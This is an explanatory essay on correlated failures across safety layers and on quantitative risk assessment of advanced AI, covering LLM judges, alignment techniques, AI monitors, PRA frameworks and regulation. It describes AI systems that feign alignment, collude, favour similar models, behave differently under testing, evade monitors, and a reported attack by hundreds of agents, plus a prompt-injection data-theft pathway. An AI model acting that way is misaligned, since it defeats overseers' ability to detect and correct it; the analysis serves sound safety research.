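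German roads had about one death per 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a company would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, at a cost of more than €1 trillion, to show directly that a car's vision system is much safer than that. Using two independent systems would reduce the requirement to 52 million images, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. The company would also have to prove that the correlation was low enough, which would take about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

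These totals depend on several rough assumptions, such as how much safer than people the public wants robots to be. The comparison between them is more reliable because it depends mainly on the formula.

### Neural networks and vehicle sensors

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 for two networks trained on the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when each network was trained on a different half of the images. Changing a network's design or its random starting values made almost no difference.

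They also trained networks to avoid each other's mistakes. Strong pressure to do so brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent. Milder pressure raised the accuracy of a pair by almost one percentage point.

In a group of five networks, each about 91 per cent accurate, all five misread the same letter about four times in 100. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about six times in a million.

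Different views of the same object worked much better. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from its own angle, the average correlation between their errors was 0.24. All five were wrong at once about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. These networks were less accurate to begin with, and the angles were only a crude substitute for a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner). Still, a system that receives different information is less likely to make the same mistake as another than one that has only been trained differently. The sensors on a real car might fail together even less often, since sunlight that blinds a camera does not affect radar.

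*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that carmakers often waste this advantage by merging data from all the sensors into one picture of the road. The software then relies on every sensor and may not cope when one fails. The paper recommends separate sensing systems, each good enough to guide the car alone. The design is sensible, but the paper only argues for it and doesn't measure the correlation between failures.

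Separate sensors can also share faults unrelated to the weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under isolated conditions such as glare, but not when the fault is in calibration or software. If a car has the wrong mounting positions for its sensors, each sensor can appear healthy while their pictures of the road no longer match. A software delay can also corrupt the data before the car compares the sensors. Measuring the correlation only in rain and sunlight would miss both faults.

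### Shared errors in language models

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, but the checker is of little use if it makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. They used results from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and the other by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

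| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

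The random baseline makes the agreement look somewhat more worrying than it is, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and people answering independently would also agree more often than chance. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case two good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong at once, which an engineer would need to calculate the risk of a joint failure.

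Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that deals with part of this. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar good models are. Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance, given the models' accuracy, and divide by the maximum possible excess:

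κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they are identical. The calculation also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

One possible explanation, which follows from Eckhardt and Lee, is that better models have stopped making mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes are on questions that are hard for all models. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so this probably explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which may mean that common training methods contribute. Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, and neither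 can establish what causes the similarity.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen series, judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 per cent for a Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

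### How much a group of models adds

When several models estimate a quantity, averaging their answers cancels only the errors they do not share. If N models have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of this many independent models:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 1/0.591, or about 1.7. Removing questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5 per cent, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for panels of AI judges.

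Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The models rarely all failed on the same question, since at least one was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but the majority answer was not always the correct one.

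This last figure is also the best evidence in favour of using several models. If a person or a reliable test can check the candidate answers, a set that includes the right one 98 per cent of the time is very useful. A programmer, for instance, can test a proposed fix by running it, regardless of how many models voted for it. But where AI models are meant to supervise work that people cannot check, there may be no such test.

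Using models from different companies may add less diversity than it seems to. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only two to seven percentage points. Among the small models that made numerical estimates, those from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest. A buyer who wants diversity would do better to measure the models' joint errors than to rely on their having different developers.

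### Where the dependence comes from

Much of the similarity probably comes from the training data, since developers draw on the same public internet. Gottschalk and colleagues found that separating the data was the easiest way to reduce correlation. Models can also share a base model. Two of Meta's Llama models, both built on the same language model, chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Similar training methods may also produce the same habits in models that began differently.

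Dependence can also increase after testing, when conditions change. In the earlier example, each program failed on 90 per cent of the hard inputs, which made up 1 per cent of the total. If the system moves to a new country or a new kind of task and hard inputs grow to 10 per cent, joint failures rise from 0.8 to 8 per cent of all inputs, even though neither program has changed. Every copy used in the new conditions becomes less reliable at the same time.

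Attackers raise the risk further because they do not choose inputs at random. An attacker who can find the hard inputs will use only those, and both programs will then fail 81 per cent of the time. A defender can learn almost nothing about this risk from the average failure rate. A second safeguard still helps if its weak points are different, but an attack that works on one model will often be worth trying on a similar one.

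Identical copies of a system are the extreme case of dependent failure, particularly if they can communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so treating each agent's misconduct as an independent event would have been a serious mistake.

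Even without attackers, shared errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent and random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, around 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error does not explain the whole excess. But an applicant misjudged by one model could not rely on the next employer's model to correct the mistake.

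### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

Alignment techniques are methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. No technique is fully reliable, so companies describe their approach as defence in depth, meaning that they use several techniques so that if one fails, another may still work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions.

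In their example, ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. As with the reactor shutdown systems, the result depends almost entirely on the chance that a single condition defeats every technique.

Dung and Mai considered seven such conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept weaker performance.
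- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure computer code, causes bad behaviour in general.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but carries the lessons over to new situations in a dangerous way.

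They then judged which conditions could defeat each of seven techniques. The counts below come from their summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
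| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

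The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five failure conditions. All three rely on feedback about outputs, so a model that can fool the evaluator may get past all of them. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai suggest trying to combine the two techniques. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

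Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and the exact counts deserve little weight. Their text and table are sometimes inconsistent. For example, they mention deception and collusion as risks for iterated amplification in the text but not in the table, and including them would raise its count from two to four. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which companies would use alongside these techniques.

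A more basic limitation is that the table contains no probabilities. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception may miss different deceptive models, so sharing a condition does not prove that they fail together. Techniques with no listed condition in common may also share one that nobody thought of. Unwillingness to pay differs from the other six conditions because it prevents developers from using a technique at all.

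The analysis is best read as a list of common causes to investigate, like the one Lewis and colleagues drew up for reactors. It gives a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of the first three techniques, but it cannot supply the right number to use in place of the product. Experiments could help. Goel and colleagues mention work in which "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, acted much like training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers had proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, so a safety estimate that counted them as two separate layers would have been too optimistic.

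### What to measure before multiplying

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is always valid if the second is the probability that the second safeguard fails *when the first has already failed*. The mistake is to use the second safeguard's ordinary failure rate instead. An analyst therefore needs to collect cases that got past the first safeguard and count how many also get past the second.

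Suppose an AI monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. Its developers collect 300 of those misses and give them to a second monitor, which catches them all. With 95 per cent confidence, the second monitor's failure rate on such cases is below about 1 per cent, so both monitors miss fewer than about one harmful action in 100,000. Collecting the 300 misses took about 300,000 harmful actions. Two independent monitors would both miss one in a million, and the developers would need 3,000 misses, from three million harmful actions, to support that figure. They would need the same three million actions to test the pair directly, as Gottschalk and colleagues found for cars.

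The developers could find misses with less effort by searching for actions that fool the first monitor. This would be a good test against an attacker who searches in the same way, but those actions may differ from the ones the monitor would miss in ordinary use. Misses from ordinary use therefore support an estimate for accidents, while misses found by searching support a separate estimate for deliberate attacks.

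Exam questions are convenient for these experiments because models get many of them wrong, but a correlation between common mistakes may not hold for rare and serious ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), for example, represents shared error by a hidden factor that affects every model. It uses a Gaussian copula, a formula that lets an analyst set each model's error rate separately from the dependence between models. Unless the correlation is perfect, the formula implies that the chance of a second model failing when the first does falls towards zero as failures become rarer. An analyst who fitted it to everyday errors and applied it to catastrophic failures would therefore be assuming that catastrophic failures hardly ever coincide, without having tested this.

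The result would hold only for the versions and conditions that the developers tested. If an update later put both monitors on the same base model, the old measurement would be a poor guide to how often the new pair fails together. Without a current measurement or an assumption about dependence, the developers could conclude only that the pair would miss no more harmful actions than the better monitor alone, here one in 1,000.

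## Risk assessments of advanced AI and how they have been received

Some published estimates of the danger from advanced AI are guesses, in which an expert gives a probability without showing how they reached it. Others are ratings, in which an assessor labels a risk "low" or "level 7", for example. A few are calculations that combine several inputs, as a reactor PRA does. However, most of those inputs are also guesses, because advanced AI has no failure records like those that reactor analysts have for pumps and diesel generators.

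The best-known guesses come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported by Katja Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5 per cent. Another group, chosen at random from the same researchers, gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording. The survey recorded only the numbers, so nobody can check the reasoning behind them, and no particular decision depended on the result.

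### A probability of losing control

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had earlier helped to find the gap in the collider safety argument, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a very advanced AI. He named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. Tegmark put the probability at over 90 per cent if companies raced to build such systems. Unlike the AEC, which had wanted a number to reassure the public, he hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would alarm governments and create the political will for international safety rules.

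The calculation behind the proposal is in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues. It treats supervision as a game between a weaker AI, the overseer, and a stronger one, and uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the stronger player is rated d points higher, the weaker one wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

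Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games that stand in for supervision, and measured how performance in each game changed with general ability. In one game, a model tries to hide a flaw in code and another tries to find it.

They then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next stage. The overseer has to win every stage, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities. If catching a cheat is easier than cheating, and this gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, a single stage across a gap of 400 points succeeds half the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76 per cent of the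 time and the whole chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. With four stages, the chain's chance of success drops to 52 per cent, because there are more chances to fail. Without the advantage, splitting the gap in two would reduce the chance of success from 9 to 6 per cent.

At a gap of 400 points, the best chains succeeded 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three. A failure rate of 90 per cent therefore fits some of the games but not the debate, where it was 48 per cent. Treating any of these failure rates as the probability of losing control requires assuming that the games resemble real supervision, that the measured trends continue for systems far stronger than any tested, that the stages fail independently, and that one failure is enough to lose control for good. The last assumption could make the estimate much too high,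 since a developer might notice a failure and shut the system down. Assuming independence could make it too high or too low. Other researchers can repeat the games but cannot yet test whether they predict anything about a superhuman AI. No licensing or release decision depended on the figure.

### The nuclear method adapted

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the nuclear method. The researchers, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, provide a spreadsheet that guides an assessor through the work. The spreadsheet was an early version, still in its first user tests.

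A reactor analyst can start from a list of components, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known functions and failure rates. The assessor works instead through a list of the system's features, which fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as biochemistry
- "affordances", meaning what the system can reach or use, such as the internet
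- the parts of the world it could harm, such as the power grid

The assessor supposes that each feature in turn reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm then becomes possible. This includes harm from a system that does something well, such as devising a new scam, and from one that does something badly, such as misjudging conditions at a nuclear power station. Deeper assessments also cover pairs of features, since a system that understands hacking is more dangerous if it also has privileged access to a network.

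The assessor next traces how each hazard could lead to harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores it, retrieves it later while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. An assessor can work forwards from the assistant's features, as in an event tree, or backwards from the data breach, as in a fault tree. The assessor can also consider how harm might grow as it spreads. For example, if many hospitals adopt the same biased diagnostic model, small errors could add up to a serious problem for one group of patients.

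The assessor then rates the severity of the outcome on six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths or an equivalent harm. Wisakanto and colleagues derived the boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on) and rounding the results. They chose this sequence because its steps grow quickly and produce convenient bands, so the boundaries aren't based on accident records.

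For likelihood there are nine levels, mostly a factor of ten apart. The assessor breaks the pathway into steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the three values are 0.3, 0.02 and 0.05. Their product, the probability over the assessment period, is 3 × 10^-4, which falls in the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If each value should have been three times as high, the probability would be 27 times as high, but it would move up only one band. Wide bands therefore hide large errors, which suits inputs as rough as these. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that result can be evidence for one of the steps, but the assessor still has to judge whether real attackers would do as well.

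Finally, the spreadsheet looks up each combination of severity and likelihood in a table and assigns it a risk level from 0 to 9. All the combinations below receive level 7. The last column gives the lowest number of deaths in the severity band multiplied by the lowest probability in the likelihood band.

| Deaths | Likelihood | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | at least 1 in 10 | 70 |
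| 40,000 or more | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 400 |
| 3.5 million or more | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,500 |
| 500 million or more | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 million or more | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 500 |

Risks with the same rating can differ about 70-fold in expected deaths. The headline result is the highest level that any scenario receives, whereas a reactor's core damage frequency is a sum across scenarios. A system with fifty level 5 scenarios would therefore get the same headline result as a system with one. Using the highest level makes it hard to hide a single alarming scenario among many mild ones, but the result does not estimate total risk. When team members still disagree after discussion, the spreadsheet uses the highest well-supported estimate, so a larger team tends to produce a higher rating for the same system.

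Under the framework, assessors must record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result depends on them. This would answer the 1978 complaint that outsiders could not follow the Reactor Safety Study. To check much of the evidence, however, an outsider would still need access to the model, which only the developer can grant. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that assessors may focus too narrowly on the examples they are given. Baruch Fischhoff's experiment with fault trees for a car is a reason to take that warning seriously. Wisakanto and colleagues report no case in which a developer or regulator used the framework to make a decision.

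### From ransomware gangs to expected losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the non-profit SaferAI, calculates losses in dollars from nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. For each kind, the researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first estimate a baseline without useful AI, then estimate how AI would change each number.

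Murray and colleagues' most detailed example is ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who encrypt a company's files, steal copies and demand a ransom. They are "affiliates", meaning they use another gang's ransomware and share the proceeds. The table shows how Murray and colleagues estimated the number of groups.

| Step | Assumption | Number left |
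|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight leading gangs | 3 with 150 each, 5 with 50 each | 700 |
| Organised groups of about ten | roughly a third | 200 |
| Groups that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Groups that both encrypt and steal | 40% | 32 |
| Groups that break in through a software flaw | 29% | about 10 |

The first figure is partly based on LockBit, a gang that had about 190 affiliates at its height, but the numbers for the other gangs are assumed. The 40 per cent figure for groups that both encrypt and steal data was the most convenient of several conflicting statistics. Other sources reported data theft in 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases, a slightly different measure. Using 90 per cent would give about 21 groups instead of 10. Murray and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40.

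They estimated the number of attempts from the working time available. Half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days

The researchers rounded this up to five. Six group members working on attacks could make six attempts a week, but the researchers halved that because no group is perfectly organised, which gives about 150 a year. A separate estimate from records of past attacks gave 350, and they settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They rejected a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for each criminal. That count probably includes every phishing email or automated scan.

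Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year make 2,000 in total. To estimate how many succeed, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining entry and moving between computers. An attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack has five steps, that each succeeds 60 per cent of the time once the previous one has, and that a successful attack costs the victim $1 million. About 8 per cent of attempts would then succeed, and the 2,000 attempts would cause about $156 million of damage a year. If AI raised the success rate of each step to 70 per cent, the damage would more than double, to about $336 million.

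No data connect an AI's test scores with the success of real criminals, so the researchers asked experts. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each estimated how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given problem from either Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking contests, or BountyBench, a test based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts then discussed their estimates and estimated again. A computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew a full set of inputs from that expert's answers. This preserves any tendency of one expert to give high estimates throughout, much as a simulation should use one shared failure rate for two pumps of the same model.

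The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. One gave a figure that was one-third of the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer however hard the test problem was. The average estimate of the total loss was higher than three-quarters of the individual samples, so a few very high values raised it substantially.

The experts covered only the ransomware scenario because collecting their estimates took so much effort. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible results. When the imaginary experts repeated the ransomware exercise, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of counts and damage were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate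 of the increase in losses was sometimes more than ten times that of the imaginary experts. The imaginary experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

With the AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state. The imaginary experts had suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and this alone can reduce an average. For example, if the 95th percentile of a log-normal estimate falls from ten to three times the median, the mean falls by more than half with no change in the median.

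Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but think comparisons between scenarios may be useful. The espionage result is a reason for caution about comparisons too, since even the direction of the change may come from how the ranges were estimated. The strongest argument for the exercise is that critics can see exactly what they disagree with, such as the 40 per cent in the table, and substitute another figure.

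Few people are qualified to do this checking. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists two of the people behind the PRA framework, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and Richard Mallah, among its reviewers, while noting that a review does not imply endorsement. Both groups also use estimates from experts who may have learned from the same small literature, so agreement between the two groups would be less informative than agreement between independent ones.

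### Objections to the comparison with reactors

Cyberattack rates are harder to check than the failure rates of reactor pumps, for which an analyst can look up more records. Criminals do not publish their failed attacks, and many victims do not report successful ones. Criminals also change their methods. The Cl0p gang, for example, used to encrypt files as well as steal them but increasingly just steals them, so a model based on its old method would estimate the frequency of a kind of attack it had mostly abandoned. Defenders adapt as well, but Murray and colleagues left out this response and any safeguards on the AI itself. Leaving out the defenders' response probably makes the estimated losses too high, and leaving out the safeguards certainly does if they work at all.

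AI systems also change much faster than reactors. The NRC's two-reactor study describes a plant as it was in 2012, and most of the equipment could still be recognisable a decade later. An AI developer may replace a model within months or give an existing one new tools, and either change can invalidate the assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment after a major update or a sudden improvement in a dangerous ability such as deception. This is sensible, but a thorough enough assessment to be useful may take longer than the interval between updates. For example, the SaferAI figures for "current" AI were a year old by October 2026.

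A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. A valve cannot do this, so a long run of successful tests is evidence of how it will perform in use. If an AI can tell tests from real use, the same run is evidence only of how it behaves in tests. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability because they did not ask in the right way. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but a safety argument usually requires an upper bound.

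The possible harm also has no obvious limit, whereas a reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains. Harm from an AI can spread through computer networks, companies and other AI systems, and agents can act together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor listing scenarios therefore has no known maximum to check the list against. When a few enormous losses dominate the average, as in the study of nuclear accident costs, the total depends mainly on the worst case the assessor thought to include.

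These objections apply less to some AI risks than to others. Ransomware attacks are frequent, and insurers and police record many of them, so a forecast of next year's losses can be checked. A loss of control over a superhuman AI has never happened, and ransomware data can't be used to test an estimate of its probability. Pump failures and core melts in reactors differ in a similar way, but reactor analysts have a physical model of how pump failures lead to a melt.

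### Rankings, assumptions and fixed rules

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that assessors need not claim precision. They argue that a documented estimate to the nearest factor of ten is more useful to a decision-maker than a statement that a disaster is "plausible", and that waiting for better evidence may leave a serious risk unmanaged. They also expect the analysis to show which steps contribute most to the risk, even if the total is unreliable.

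The evidence for that last claim is weaker for AI than for engineered plants. Seven teams that assessed the same ammonia store mostly agreed on which accidents mattered, but nobody has published a similar comparison for an AI system. In the SaferAI results, none of the four inputs was consistently the most important, and some attack steps that seemed to benefit greatly from AI in one scenario became less likely to succeed in another. These may be real differences between kinds of attack or noise in the estimates. A security team could reasonably use the results to decide what to investigate, but they are not yet reliable enough to justify removing any defenses.

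The case for making assumptions visible is stronger. A reader told that three gangs have 150 affiliates each can ask where the 150 came from, but an expert who says only "5 per cent" gives readers no assumptions to question.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements. The researchers propose the same combination for AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the work and a regulator would compare the results with limits set in advance. For the gravest harms, the researchers want guarantees that do not depend on a probability. They acknowledge that nobody can give strong guarantees for today's neural networks, whose internal logic developers do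 not design, and they call for research into systems whose safety can be proved.

Some deterministic rules would not require such a proof, because they would apply to a model's surroundings. A regulator could require a developer to test hacking ability only on computers with no outside connection, or to store model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) where no single employee can copy them. An inspector could check either rule without understanding the model, as a fire inspector can check that cables are 20 feet apart. Such rules would protect against some failures that the risk assessment had missed, but they would not make a model safe once the public could use it.

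Touzet and colleagues also object to a common shortcut, in which developers test whether a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it has. A test score is only an input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other to a few hundred vetted customers. The shortcut is more practical, though, because a company can measure a score quickly, while a risk estimate requires all the guesses described above.

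### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the kind of risk assessment regulators know from other industries. Companies can sign it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer has to describe how each risk could lead to harm, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with criteria set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should not release the model.

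A release is therefore supposed to depend on the assessment. But the risk estimate may be a number, a score or a description in words, and the company chooses its own criteria, which may rest mainly on the model's capabilities. For reactors, by contrast, the NRC set numerical health objectives itself. Outside evaluators normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company sends its full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, so officials can check the assessment much more thoroughly than independent scientists can.

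Anthropic's risk reports contain ratings rather than calculated probabilities. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the organisations that use them, for example by secretly undermining safety research. The company rated the risk that such sabotage would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not negligible. METR, the group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, though not with all the reasoning. METR did the same for a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviewers saw material that the public did not, but they depended on Anthropic for most of the evidence.

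These reviews gave outsiders a better reason to believe the rating than Anthropic's word alone. The reviewers had no power over releases, and Claude Opus 4, the main subject of the pilot report, had been on sale for five months when the first review appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An unfavourable report would therefore not automatically stop the company's work.

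In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Requiring one before training would mean checking safety before the developer decides to go ahead, rather than after the model is on sale. But the model could not yet be tested, so the developer would have to argue from predictions of its abilities and from the safeguards planned for training.

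Wisakanto and colleagues point out two weaknesses of safety cases. A developer who has to argue that a system is safe may define its use too narrowly and omit the most dangerous applications, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Touzet and colleagues therefore want a separate risk model to supply evidence for the safety case. The developer would then have to look for ways the system could cause harm before arguing that it is safe.

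Illinois has put audits of AI developers into law. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor has to judge. An auditor can use documents and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety policy. Judging whether the policy is strict enough requires an independent view of the risk, and the auditor would face the same lack of data as everyone else. Peer reviewers of reactor PRAs have a detailed technical standard, but AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent for catastrophic risk.

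On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is not legally enforceable. An auditor who found a company's risk assessment inadequate could tell the board but could not stop a release, whereas the NRC can refuse to license a reactor.
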